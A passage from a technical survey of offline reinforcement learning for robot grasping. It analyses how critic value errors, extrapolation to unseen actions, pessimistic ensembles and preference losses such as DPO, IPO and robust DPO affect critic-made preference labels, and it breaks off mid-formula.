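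Adding 0.5 to every score would leave the table unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed that, for policies too, the order of the actions stays the same if all values are too high by the same amount. Van Hasselt found that after 10,000 steps in a small grid world, double Q-learning's value estimates were not much closer to the truth than Q-learning's, but its policies were clearly better.

In the roulette results, the critic overrated every bet by nearly the same amount, more than $22, so the error would hardly matter in a comparison between two bets. But the value of walking away was correct at $0, so every label comparing a bet with walking away would wrongly favor the bet.

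A consistent difference in bias is worse than random noise. If critics overrate B by 0.15 more than A on average, and s is 0.1, 64% of the labels for that pair flip. Averaging many such critics removes the noise but leaves the bias, so the share of flipped labels would rise towards 100%.

The formula also suggests that the best way to combine critics may be different for training targets and for labels. With two independent critics and s = 0.1, labels based on the lower estimate put A and B in the wrong order about 20% of the time, compared with 16% for labels based on the average. Using the lower estimate has an advantage when the critics' estimates are much less certain for one action, because it reduces that action's score more.

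### The best of ten candidates

The flip formula applies to two actions chosen in advance, but PAO-DP picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates. If all ten are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by 1.54s on average. This average error rises to 1.77s with 16 candidates and 2.25s with 50.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as overrated. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations q and s, the real part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is, on average,

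q² / (q² + s²)

Half the lead is real when the errors (s) are as large as the differences in quality (q), and only a fifth is real when the errors are twice as large.

Picking the top candidate also makes flips more likely. Suppose the recorded grasp is A, worth 0.80, and all ten candidates are variants of B, worth 0.70 each. With s = 0.1, any single candidate has a 24% chance of outscoring A, but the highest-scoring of the ten outscores A 68% of the time.

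If a second critic with independent errors compared the winning candidate with A, the flip rate would fall back to 24%. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, tested a similar separation between choosing an action and estimating its value, in a simulation with 64 candidate actions per step. One critic overrated a range of actions, and another overrated a different range. When the first critic both chose the action and supplied its value, a positive bias built up over 120 steps. When the other critic supplied the value, the bias stayed near zero, but the chosen actions were exactly the same. Using another critic to estimate the winner's value therefore doesn't improve the choice of candidate.

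Ranking candidates by the average of the first two critics minus their disagreement did produce better choices. In their full method, Zou and colleagues narrow the list of candidates only when the gap in scores is large compared with the disagreement. One could apply the same rule to labels by dropping pairs whose gap is too small compared with the disagreement. Agent Q drops close pairs, but with a fixed threshold. Zou and colleagues, however, use their scores to build training targets, and they point out that disagreement cannot reveal an error both critics share.

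### Which errors two actions share

The flip formula assumes independent errors, which is rarely true for two actions in the same state. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that the errors of a learned value function are generally dependent and that the effect is hard to quantify. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). For A against B with s = 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the flip rate from 24% to 16%, and 0.9 lowers it to about 1%.

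Fujimoto and colleagues showed that a bootstrapped estimate equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of the errors left over at each later step, which helps explain the correlation. Two actions share errors to the extent they lead to the same later states. If grasps A and B both end with the mug held upright, any mistake about the rest of the task affects both scores equally, but a mistake about whether the mug will slip from grasp B affects only B's score.

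Similar actions also tend to have similar value errors, because a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. This doesn't necessarily make their labels more reliable, since their true values are usually close too. If two grasps differ by a millimetre, their true values and their errors may both differ only slightly, and the label can be wrong if the errors differ by more than the true values do.

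For this reason, disagreement about each action separately is a poor guide to flips. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, use a more suitable measure for pairs of recorded trajectories. They train several value functions and look for pairs where

|(V₁(x) − V₂(x)) − (V₁(y) − V₂(y))|

is large. If the first value function rates both x and y 0.3 higher than the second does, the measure is zero. Yang and colleagues use it to decide which comparisons to show to people, but the same calculation could identify critic-made labels that are likely to flip.

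### Long tasks and small leads

In a long task, one action often makes little difference to the return. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which is L steps away. An action that wastes one step lowers the return by γ^(L−1) × (1 − γ). The table uses γ = 0.98 and a critic with independent errors of only s = 0.01.

| Steps to the goal | Cost of wasting one step | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
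| 10 | 0.0167 | 12% |
| 60 | 0.0061 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 49% |

At 200 steps the label is almost random, even though the critic would look very accurate on a plot of estimated against true values. Thrun and Schwartz reached a similar conclusion about Q-learning. They calculated that, with five actions, errors must stay below 0.065 to learn a 10-step path and below 0.0094 to learn a 60-step path. Among other fixes, they suggested replacing discounting with a fixed penalty per step, so that a wasted step lowers the return by the same amount at any distance from the goal.

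This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that sparse rewards produce pairs with large differences in quality. Both can be true, because the size of the difference depends on how much the choice of action affects the reward. Dropping the mug may forfeit the whole reward, while a slight detour on the way to it barely reduces the reward. A long recording contains many more chances for detours than for drops, so a method that labels every recorded state will produce many pairs with small differences.

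Sparse rewards can also make the critic's value estimates too similar. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found this in language-model reasoning and in a small controlled task where the only reward came at the end. Every step of an attempt had the same final return as its training target, which pushed the critic's values for those steps together. The problem got worse as the number of possible states increased. The finding concerns state values, so it applies most directly to comparisons between segments. A critic with this fault may still rank segments correctly, but small errors can more easily reverse the order.

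### Critics for images and action chunks

Some critics that work from images barely distinguish between actions. *Digi-Q* (2025) trained critics for agents that control devices. One critic, built on features from existing image and text models, gave Q-values that depended almost entirely on the state, so labels from it would be mostly noise.

Another critic learned from observed returns, which avoided the bias of bootstrapped targets. But its advantages were often unrelated to people's judgments of which actions made progress, perhaps because single returns are so noisy. A bootstrapped critic with features tuned for the task agreed better with those judgments. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate, but they are a reason for caution about Physical Intelligence's choice of observed returns if the aim is to compare single actions.

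Scoring action chunks should make comparisons easier. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) trains a critic on several consecutive actions, so each target reaches several steps ahead. With chunks of five, a 60-step task involves 12 rounds of bootstrapping instead of 60. The better option's lead in value is also larger. At 60 steps from the goal, wasting a whole chunk lowers the value by 0.029, nearly five times as much as wasting one step. If s stayed at 0.01, the flip probability would fall from 33% to 2%.

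But chunks have their own source of bias. A person who recorded a chunk may have reacted when the mug began to slip, but a robot that repeats those five actions without looking may drop it. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* describes its value estimates as unbiased, whereas *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) proves only that the bias is bounded when replaying recorded chunks gives roughly the recorded results, and constructs worst cases in which the bias arises. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) adds that committing to a chunk can lower the achievable return in unpredictable settings. A chunk critic can also bring back the selection effect. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* uses the highest-scoring of several sampled chunks in its targets, and its critic also picks the highest-scoring chunk when the robot acts.

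On real robots, overestimation persists even when training uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a robot arm on five tasks from camera images, while a person stepped in when it went wrong. They examined the faulty movements before these interventions in attempts that eventually succeeded. With the existing method HIL-SERL, the critic's estimates exceeded the observed return by 0.019 to 0.114, depending on the task. The true overestimate is probably larger, because the person's help raised the observed return.

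Liu and colleagues' own method, PACT, lowers the critic's targets for those faulty movements. The critic's estimates fell below the observed return by 0.042 to 0.152, so by this measure they were further off on average. Yet the robot's average success rate rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. Some of the gain came from training the policy directly on the person's corrections, which PACT also does. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes of training was 90% with the full method, 80% without the direct policy training and 60% without the change to the critic. The policy learned from the critic's scores rather than from labels made by the critic, but lowering the scores of faulty movements relative to good ones should also reduce label flips.

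## Scoring actions that the training data lack

If the critic's score for grasp A, B or C is badly wrong, training moves it towards the recorded outcomes. Grasp D appears in no recording, so its score of 0.95 comes from what the critic learned about other grasps, and more training on the same data may not correct it.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error: the critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs that the data lack. If the critic kept its scores in a table, grasp D would keep its initial score. A neural network instead bases D's score on what it learned from similar grasps, which may work much better or worse than D.

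Having only a few examples of an action causes a milder version of the same problem. If the recordings contained D once and that attempt happened to succeed, the critic would learn that D always works. If they contained D a few times among thousands of other grasps, training would fit the critic almost entirely to the others.

Bootstrapping then spreads the error to actions that are in the data. Suppose the recordings include thousands of examples of the arm approaching the mug from the left and thousands from the right. The left approach ends at the choice between A, B, C and D. The right approach ends in a state where the best grasp succeeds 85% of the time, and the critic scores it correctly. With γ = 0.95 and the best grasp in each state, the right approach is worth 0.81 and the left one 0.76. But if the target for the left approach uses the critic's score of 0.95 for its highest-rated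 grasp, the target becomes 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the label wrongly favors the left. Removing unfamiliar actions from the preference pairs would not prevent this, since both approaches are familiar. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* identifies bootstrapping from actions outside the data as a key source of instability in Q-learning and actor-critic methods.

A critic can value every recorded action correctly and still rank actions wrongly. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a world with two states and two actions, where only taking the second action in the first state earns a reward. The data show the best behavior, taking the second action in the first state and then the first action to return. The critic estimates an action's value from recorded uses of that action in similar states. It has one recording of each action, so it gives each action the same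 value in both states.

With γ = 0.9, the second action scores 5.26 and the first 4.74. Each score is correct where its action was recorded. In the second state, though, a label based on these scores would favor the unrecorded action, and a policy that follows them would repeat that action forever. Checking the critic against the recorded returns would not reveal this error.

### Standard methods on fixed data

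Fujimoto and colleagues measured the damage by training DDPG, the actor-critic method from the overestimation experiments, on three fixed datasets. They prepared the datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Dataset | Source of the data |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything another DDPG agent experienced in a million training steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions |
| Concurrent | The experience of a second agent during its own million steps of training, shared with the first agent as it came in |
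| Imitation | A million steps from a fully trained expert |

In all three cases, the agent that could not act for itself did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent case is the most informative, because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same experience, yet there was a large performance gap in every trial. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the result corrected the estimate, whereas the other agent's overrated actions might never be tried. When trained on expert data, this other agent soon learned to take actions the expert never took, because the critic rated them highly.

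Learning from a fixed dataset can work. On two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random actions, which were enough to cover the few possible situations. The problem can also occur with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that standard methods trained on fixed data from Atari games, which have only a handful of moves, did worse than both the behavior policy and an ordinary DQN trained by playing the games.

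None of these experiments used preference labels. DDPG adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises the critic's score, so it quickly finds actions that the critic overrates. A method that labels a few sampled candidates should find such actions more slowly, but its critic has no better information about them.

### Unseen states

When the improved policy acts after training, it may also reach states that the data lack. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this problem does not arise while the critic trains. Every training target uses a recorded state, so only the action can be unfamiliar.

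The same is true of labels made from a fixed dataset, because each one compares two actions in a recorded state. Suppose the labels teach the robot a faster approach, and its arm is now still swinging when it reaches the mug from above. If no recording shows a swinging arm, no label compares grasps in that state, and the policy has to generalize from steadier situations even if every label is correct. If someone then records the new attempts and labels them with the old critic, both the state and the actions may be unfamiliar to it. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar actions helps little here, since it may lower all the candidates' scores by a similar amount and leave their order to chance.

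### Proposing only familiar candidates

One remedy is to keep unseen actions out of the comparison. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. The model generates several candidates, a second network adjusts each within a small range, and BCQ picks the one the critic scores highest. BCQ chooses the next action in the critic's training targets the same way, which also limits the spread of errors through bootstrapping. Each target uses a weighted average of two critics' estimates, with more weight on the lower one, to discourage actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

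BCQ matched or outperformed the behavior policy on all three datasets and on a fourth, much noisier dataset of 100,000 steps, where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time. Allowing larger adjustments to the proposed actions clearly lowered performance on the expert data and made the critic less stable.

For preference labels, this remedy leaves every score unchanged. It makes a comparison between D and A less likely, but D still wins whenever they are compared. PAO-DP already takes its candidates from a behavior model, and D still won some of the comparisons in the earlier example. Fujimoto and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in BCQ. With slightly different settings, its values sometimes became unstable late in training on one simulated robot, and the researchers suspected that the generative model had begun to propose unfamiliar actions.

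A stricter filter could reject any candidate whose probability under the behavior model falls below a threshold. But this would remove good rare actions along with bad ones, and it depends on the model's probabilities being accurate where data are scarce.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid unseen actions in training altogether. Their critic needs to know how well the robot could do from the next state, which would normally mean finding the highest-rated action there. They estimate this from recorded actions only, using two losses:

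loss for V = |τ − 1(δ < 0)| × δ², where δ = Q(s, a) − V(s)

loss for Q = (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The term 1(δ < 0) equals 1 when the recorded action scores below V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, actions scoring above and below V get equal weight, and V is the average score of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.7, actions above V get weight 0.7 and those below it get 0.3, which raises V. The resulting V is called an expectile. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the score of the best recorded action.

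For the four grasps, with the recordings split equally between A, B and C, the critic's scores give these values:

| τ | V for the state above the mug |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| approaching 1 | 0.78 |

D's score of 0.95 does not affect any of them. The target for the left approach would be at most 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.74, so the label would correctly favor the right approach.

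The two losses are separate because an action can succeed by luck. Fitting a high expectile directly to single outcomes would give grasp C's successes more weight than its failures and overestimate C's value. Instead, Q first averages over each action's outcomes, and V then gives more weight to the better actions.

Implicit Q-learning therefore stops D's score from spreading but does not correct it. Kostrikov and colleagues never need that score, because they train their policy by weighted regression on recorded actions. PAO-DP and EDA use the same kind of critic to score new candidates, including some that may resemble D. The critic's training never involved such actions, so the method's main safeguard no longer applies during labelling. A preference method that kept the safeguard would have to compare only recorded actions, and recordings rarely contain two actions from the same state.

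*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds a flow policy on implicit Q-learning, typically with τ = 0.7, and computes advantages from the lower of two Q-estimates. It uses these advantages to find good actions within the dataset, which is closer to implicit Q-learning's original purpose than scoring new actions.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, does change the scores of unseen actions. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

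loss = α × (average Q over actions from μ − average Q over recorded actions) + ½ × (Q(s, a) − target)²

Here μ is a distribution that favors actions with high scores. The first part of the penalty lowers those scores, the second raises the scores of recorded actions, and α sets the strength of both. Levine and colleagues explain that the last term pulls the scores of recorded actions toward their targets but does not do this for unseen actions, so the penalty can freely lower an unseen action's falsely high score.

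The effect on ranking is easiest to see in a critic that stores its scores in a table. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1),

where β(a|s) is the action's share of the recordings in that state. D's share is zero, so nothing limits how far its score can fall, and every recorded grasp eventually beats it. In a neural network the fall is smaller, because D shares parameters with similar recorded grasps.

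The same formula lowers the scores of rare actions relative to common ones, even if both appear in the data. Suppose A makes up 10% of the recordings, B 60% and C 30%, while μ gives each a probability of one third. Even if the targets equal the true success rates, α = 0.05 lowers the score of A from 0.80 to 0.68 and raises that of B from 0.70 to 0.72, so B is labeled as preferred. The actions of an unusually skilled operator who contributed only a few recordings could lose many comparisons this way.

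Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's average value under the critic does not exceed its true value. Without the second half of the penalty, every action's score stays below its true value, but the critic is more pessimistic than necessary if only the average matters. Neither guarantee ensures that the critic ranks two actions correctly, which a reliable label requires. The proof for individual actions also assumes that μ picks only actions that occur in the data, so it does not formally cover D.

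*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how, as α grows, recorded actions score higher on average than the policy's own. If each pair contains one recorded action and one sampled action, a strong penalty will therefore make the recorded one score higher nearly every time. Training on such labels would be close to plain imitation, which is safe but makes the critic almost irrelevant.

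### Ensembles and lower confidence bounds

An ensemble offers a way to penalize actions according to how uncertain their scores are. Several critics start from different random parameters and train on the same data. On familiar actions their scores should be similar, while on unseen actions nothing forces them to agree. A lower confidence bound subtracts the disagreement from the average:

lower bound = mean − ρ × standard deviation

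Suppose five critics give D the scores 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.85. The mean is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.32. With ρ = 1 the lower bound is 0.24, so A now wins. The table also includes a new grasp, E, which is absent from the data but better than A. Its five scores are 1.00, 0.60, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.90. (All these numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

| Grasp | True success rate | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lower bound, ρ = 1 |
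|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Averaging alone ranks D below A and B but still wrongly above C. Subtracting the disagreement moves D below C too, but it also moves E, the best grasp available, below A and B, so the labels now train the policy to avoid it. In this example, only values of ρ between about 0.37 and 0.47 rank both D and E correctly, and that range can't be found from the recordings because they contain neither grasp.

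Whether such a mistake matters depends on what the labels are for. Rejecting E means missing a possible improvement in the success rate from 0.80 to 0.90, while accepting D could lower it to 0.10. Some pessimism is easy to justify for a robot that can break things. But the purpose of training on sampled alternatives is to find actions like E, and if the labeller rejects all of them, the policy gains little more than it would from weighted regression.

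A more basic weakness is that the critics may agree and still be wrong. They share training data and usually a network design, so they may extrapolate in the same way. If all five gave D a score near 0.95, the standard deviation would be close to zero and D would win again.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well disagreement identifies unseen actions. They trained a policy on a million steps of expert data for the Hopper robot, with the sole objective of choosing actions on which an ensemble of critics agreed. If disagreement identified unseen actions perfectly, the policy would have imitated the expert. It did not keep to the expert's actions with either four or ten critics, although the value estimates became stable. Stable values are therefore weak evidence that an ensemble can rank an unseen action correctly.

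Larger ensembles may not solve this. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt cite earlier work suggesting that large ensembles can become redundant when training uses their minimum, because the members lose their independence. But they also cite a finding that ensembles may perform better because they let the policy take some unseen actions.

### How much pessimism is too much

Fang and colleagues compared a lower bound with the ensemble minimum in their method, Diffusion Actor-Critic, which normally uses ten critics. They chose a different ρ for each of three simulated robots. Each score in the table is the average over three datasets for one robot.

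| Robot | ρ | Score with the lower bound | Score with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.5 | 105.3 | 105.0 |
| Walker2d | 1.0 | 102.4 | 86.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 71.1 | 45.2 |

The lowest of ten normally distributed scores lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. At ρ = 1.5 the two rules are therefore almost equally pessimistic, which probably explains their near-identical results for Hopper. The lower bound's advantage grows as ρ falls, and it is largest for HalfCheetah, where ρ = 0 and the lower bound is just the mean. On one HalfCheetah dataset the score rose from 43.2 to 99.1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that excess pessimism can do harm than that a particular formula is better.

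Too little pessimism also fails. On one Walker2d dataset, ρ = 0.5 let the critics' values grow without limit, and the policy did not learn. Fang and colleagues recommend the smallest ρ that prevents this growth. The rule is practical because runaway values can be seen during training, without a robot trial. But a critic whose values stay finite can still rank actions incorrectly, for example by scoring D higher than A.

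Another reason for caution in applying these results to labels is that Fang and colleagues use the lower bound only in the critics' training targets. When the finished policy acts, it samples ten actions and picks the one with the highest mean score. This may be safe because their policy training already keeps those samples close to the data. A labeller that scored candidates the same way would give D its mean of 0.56 and prefer it to C. To account for the ensemble's disagreement about D, the labeller has to subtract that disagreement from the mean when it compares the two actions.

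### Calibrating the disagreement

In CARE-VI, Zou and colleagues address errors that their two critics share by setting a minimum uncertainty, which applies even when the critics agree perfectly. They fix this minimum before evaluation and check it on held-out data. The method narrows its list of candidates only when the gap in scores is large enough, and the minimum uncertainty sets a lower limit on that required gap.

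The rule, applied to a single preference pair with their floor of 0.05 and a permitted error rate of 10%, would require a gap of about 0.27 even between actions on which the critics agree. The labeller would keep the pairs A over C (a gap of 0.33) and B over C (0.30), but drop A over B (0.03).

If both critics scored D at 0.95, D would lead A by only 0.17, so the labeller would drop that pair too, and the floor would prevent a wrong label. But D would lead C by 0.50, well above the floor, so the labeller would keep a badly wrong label.

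This is because the rule's guarantee limits how far the observed gap between two scores differs from the gap one would expect on average from such critics. If those critics overrate D on average, the expected gap is wrong. Zou and colleagues' calibration passed all 272 of its checks, including some in which the same noise affected both critics, but the noise was simulated and random. Checks on held-out recordings would also be limited in the offline case, because the recordings come from the same behavior policy as the training data and are just as unlikely to contain D.

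On simulated robots that kept collecting new experience, replacing the adaptive list and the disagreement penalty with a fixed list ranked by mean score lowered returns by 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the underlying algorithm. The adaptive list and the penalty could help more offline, without new experience, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

### Telling good unseen actions from bad ones

All these forms of pessimism treat D and E alike to some degree. Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate them by predicting where each action leads. Their method, ADAC, first learns three models from the recorded data: a behavior model, a value function for states, and a transition model that predicts the next state. It then computes an advantage for any action, seen or unseen:

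advantage = value of the action's predicted next state − κ-quantile of the same value for 25 actions from the behavior model

ADAC's advantage differs from the usual one, which compares an action with the policy's average. ADAC adds a multiple of its advantage to the critic's training target to raise the value of promising unseen actions and lower that of poor ones.

Suppose the states after grasps A, B and C are worth 0.78, 0.75 and 0.45. With κ = 0.55, the typical threshold is 0.75. If the transition model correctly predicts that E leads to a firm hold on the mug, a state worth 0.90, E scores +0.15. If it predicts that D lets the mug slip, a state worth 0.10, D scores −0.65. An ensemble's lower bound would have lowered the scores of both actions.

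Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a maze where a point has to reach a goal. They collected 853 successful but roundabout routes. The shortest possible path takes about 142 steps, and no recorded route took fewer than 175. Many of ADAC's 300 test routes ran straight from start to goal, which none of the recorded routes did. Diffusion Q-learning mostly kept to the three recorded corridors. It is the same method without the advantage term, so the comparison isolates that term's effect well. It is less clear how many individual steps on the straight routes were unseen, since parts of those routes may resemble pieces of recorded ones.

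Chen and colleagues compiled average scores on the D4RL benchmark for several of the methods above. The table lists these scores and Fang and colleagues' results.

| Method | Treatment of unseen actions | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Proposes familiar candidates | not listed | 23.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Lowers their scores | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Leaves them out of training | 77.0 | 63.0 |
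| Diffusion Q-learning | Keeps the policy near the data | 88.0 | 69.6 |
| Diffusion Actor-Critic | Also subtracts critic disagreement | 92.9 | 76.7 |
| ADAC | Rewards or penalizes predicted results | 91.2 | 80.6 |

Only the last three methods use diffusion policies, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from how each method treats unseen actions. The closest comparison is again between ADAC and diffusion Q-learning. ADAC scores 3 points higher on locomotion and 11 points higher on AntMaze, where rewards are sparse and good routes are rare in the data. It also needs different settings for the two groups. A lower κ, which makes it easier for an unseen action to get a bonus, worked better on AntMaze than on locomotion.

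ADAC's advantage could serve as the score in a preference pair, though Chen and colleagues do not use it that way. Its reliability would depend mainly on the transition model, which was trained on the same recordings and so has no examples of D either. This matters little in the maze, because a point moves in much the same way everywhere. Predicting whether an untried grasp will hold a mug is much harder, and a model trained mostly on successful lifts may predict another success, which would give D a bonus.

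ADAC's value function can overestimate a state's value when outcomes are random, because Chen and colleagues fit a high expectile directly to single outcomes, some of which are lucky. Kostrikov and colleagues avoided this shortcut. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that moderate settings of τ, between 0.6 and 0.8, worked best.

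## What preference losses do with certain but fallible labels

Every safeguard described so far misses some wrong labels, and the harm these do depends partly on the loss used to train the policy. DPO's loss is a poor match for a critic's hard labels because it is derived from a preference model in which the worse option sometimes wins, whereas a fixed critic always gives the same pair the same label.

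### DPO when one action always wins

For each pair, DPO's loss depends on a single number, the gap g between two log-ratios:

g = log(π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s))

loss = −log σ(βg)

The gap g starts at zero and grows as the policy shifts from the rejected action to the preferred one. Suppose many people compare grasps A and B, and 73% choose A. The labels for B then stop the gap from growing once βg reaches 1, where the implied probability that A wins is also 73%. If all the labels are for A, nothing stops the gap from growing, because the loss keeps falling without reaching a minimum. It is 0.69 at βg = 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5.

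Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that hard labels override the pull towards the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an action can win every time only if its score is infinitely higher. The penalty for leaving the reference policy is finite. Even if all the probability moves to D, which starts at 1%, the penalty is only β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. No value of β can outweigh an infinite difference in scores, so the policy that minimizes the loss never takes the rejected action. The critic rates A only 0.03 above B, but the hard label turns that into an infinite difference.

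In a small test with three actions and one label per pair, Azar and colleagues found that DPO put all the probability on the winning action at every β they tried. They also point out that DPO drives an action's probability to zero if it never wins a comparison. They expect this to be common in real data, where many actions appear only once or twice. If grasp E, the good unseen grasp, appears in only one pair and a pessimistic critic ranks it below A, DPO trains the policy never to choose E.

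People's labels can also look certain by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three people chosen at random will all pick A about half the time. With people, though, collecting more labels would reveal the disagreement.

In practice, training stops before the gap becomes infinite, so Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze preference training after a finite number of steps. A larger β still helps limit how far the policy strays, since an implied probability of 99% requires a gap of 4.6 with β = 1 but 46 with β = 0.1. How far it strays also depends on when training stops.

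Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a fixed target:

loss = (g − 1/(2β))²

If two actions start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO raises the winner's probability to 62% with β = 1 and to 99.3% with β = 0.1. The coefficient β therefore controls the size of the change, which also limits the harm from a wrong label.

One could also train on the scores themselves, as Behavior Preference Regression does. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise distills a reward model's scores into a language model. It adds a pessimistic version because the reward model may be unreliable, as a critic may be too.

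### Label smoothing

PAO-DP keeps hard labels but allows for some of them to be wrong. If a fraction q of the labels are flips, the loss weights each label by 1 − q and its opposite by q:

loss = −(1 − q) × log σ(βg) − q × log σ(−βg)

This is label smoothing. Its slope with respect to βg is σ(βg) − (1 − q), which is zero when the implied probability of a win equals 1 − q. The best gap is therefore

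g = log((1 − q)/q) / β

If the gap grows beyond this point, the loss rises and training narrows the gap again. The table shows how much the best gap changes the odds of the preferred action against the rejected one, for two values of β.

| Assumed share of wrong labels, q | log((1 − q)/q) | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | × 9 | × 3.5 billion |
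| 0.2 | 1.39 | × 4 | × 1 million |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | × 1.5 | × 58 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | none |

A finite gap can still be enormous. PAO-DP uses a coefficient of 0.1 on every task, so smoothing with q = 0.1 barely limits the policy by itself. Consider the wrong label that prefers D to A. The starting policy chooses D once for every 33 times it chooses A. With q = 0.4 and β = 1, this label alone would raise D's share to one for every 22. With β = 0.1, D would become more likely than A. (PAO-DP's imitation loss also holds the policy back, so these figures overstate how far it would move.)

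Label smoothing gives every pair the same soft label. With q = 0.2, the preferences for A over B and D over A are both treated as 80% certain, even though the critic scores A 0.03 above B and D 0.17 above A.

### What smoothing did for PAO-DP

Zhang and colleagues found that scores on a large AntMaze dataset improved steadily as q rose from 0 to 0.4. On the Kitchen dataset with complete demonstrations, q made almost no difference. They set q separately for each dataset, using 0 for that Kitchen dataset, 0.4 for both large mazes and 0.1 or 0.2 for most of the others.

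Their explanation is that the maze data are noisier, so the critic makes more labeling errors and the policy benefits when training allows for them. This is plausible because in a long task the flip rate can approach 50% for actions far from the goal.

But smoothing also restrains the policy, which could help even if every label were correct. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the best gap 5.4 times smaller. IPO has the same target gap as q = 0.38 but makes no assumption about wrong labels. PAO-DP used q = 0.5 for one medium maze and did about as well as weighted regression there, which also suggests that restraint helps. At that value, the loss only keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its value in the reference policy.

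One could separate the two explanations by leaving q at 0 and restraining the policy in another way, such as by giving the preference loss less weight. Zhang and colleagues varied that weight, but they report results only for the Kitchen dataset, where q hardly mattered either. A more direct check would be to restart the simulator from the same state and try both actions in each pair. If far fewer than 40% of the labels were wrong, restraint would be the better explanation.

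### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that label smoothing biases the loss. Their robust DPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

loss = [(1 − q) × L(label) − q × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2q)

L is the ordinary DPO loss and q is now the actual flip rate, which has to be below one half. To see why the subtraction works, write L⁺ for the loss with the correct label and L⁻ for the loss with the wrong one. A correct label arrives with probability 1 − q and a wrong one with probability q, so the average loss is

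[(1 − q)² L⁺ − q(1 − q) L⁻ + q(1 − q) L⁻ − q² L⁺] / (1 − 2q) = L⁺

The terms in L⁻ cancel, and (1 − q)² − q² equals 1 − 2q, so on average the policy trains as if every label were correct.

For a single pair, however, robust DPO and label smoothing have opposite effects. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards the labeled winner when q = 0.4. A negative number means a push towards the loser.

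| Implied probability that the labeled winner wins | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.30 | 2.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.39 | 2.01 |

The robust loss never stops pushing, and this matters more than how hard it pushes, because dividing by 1 − 2q only rescales the loss. A push that never fades is safe only if wrong labels on similar pairs push the other way. At the start of training, 60% of the labels push the right way with a force of 2.5 and 40% push the wrong way with the same force, so the net force is 0.5, exactly what DPO would apply with correct labels.

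Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's parameters is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2q) × √(d/n),

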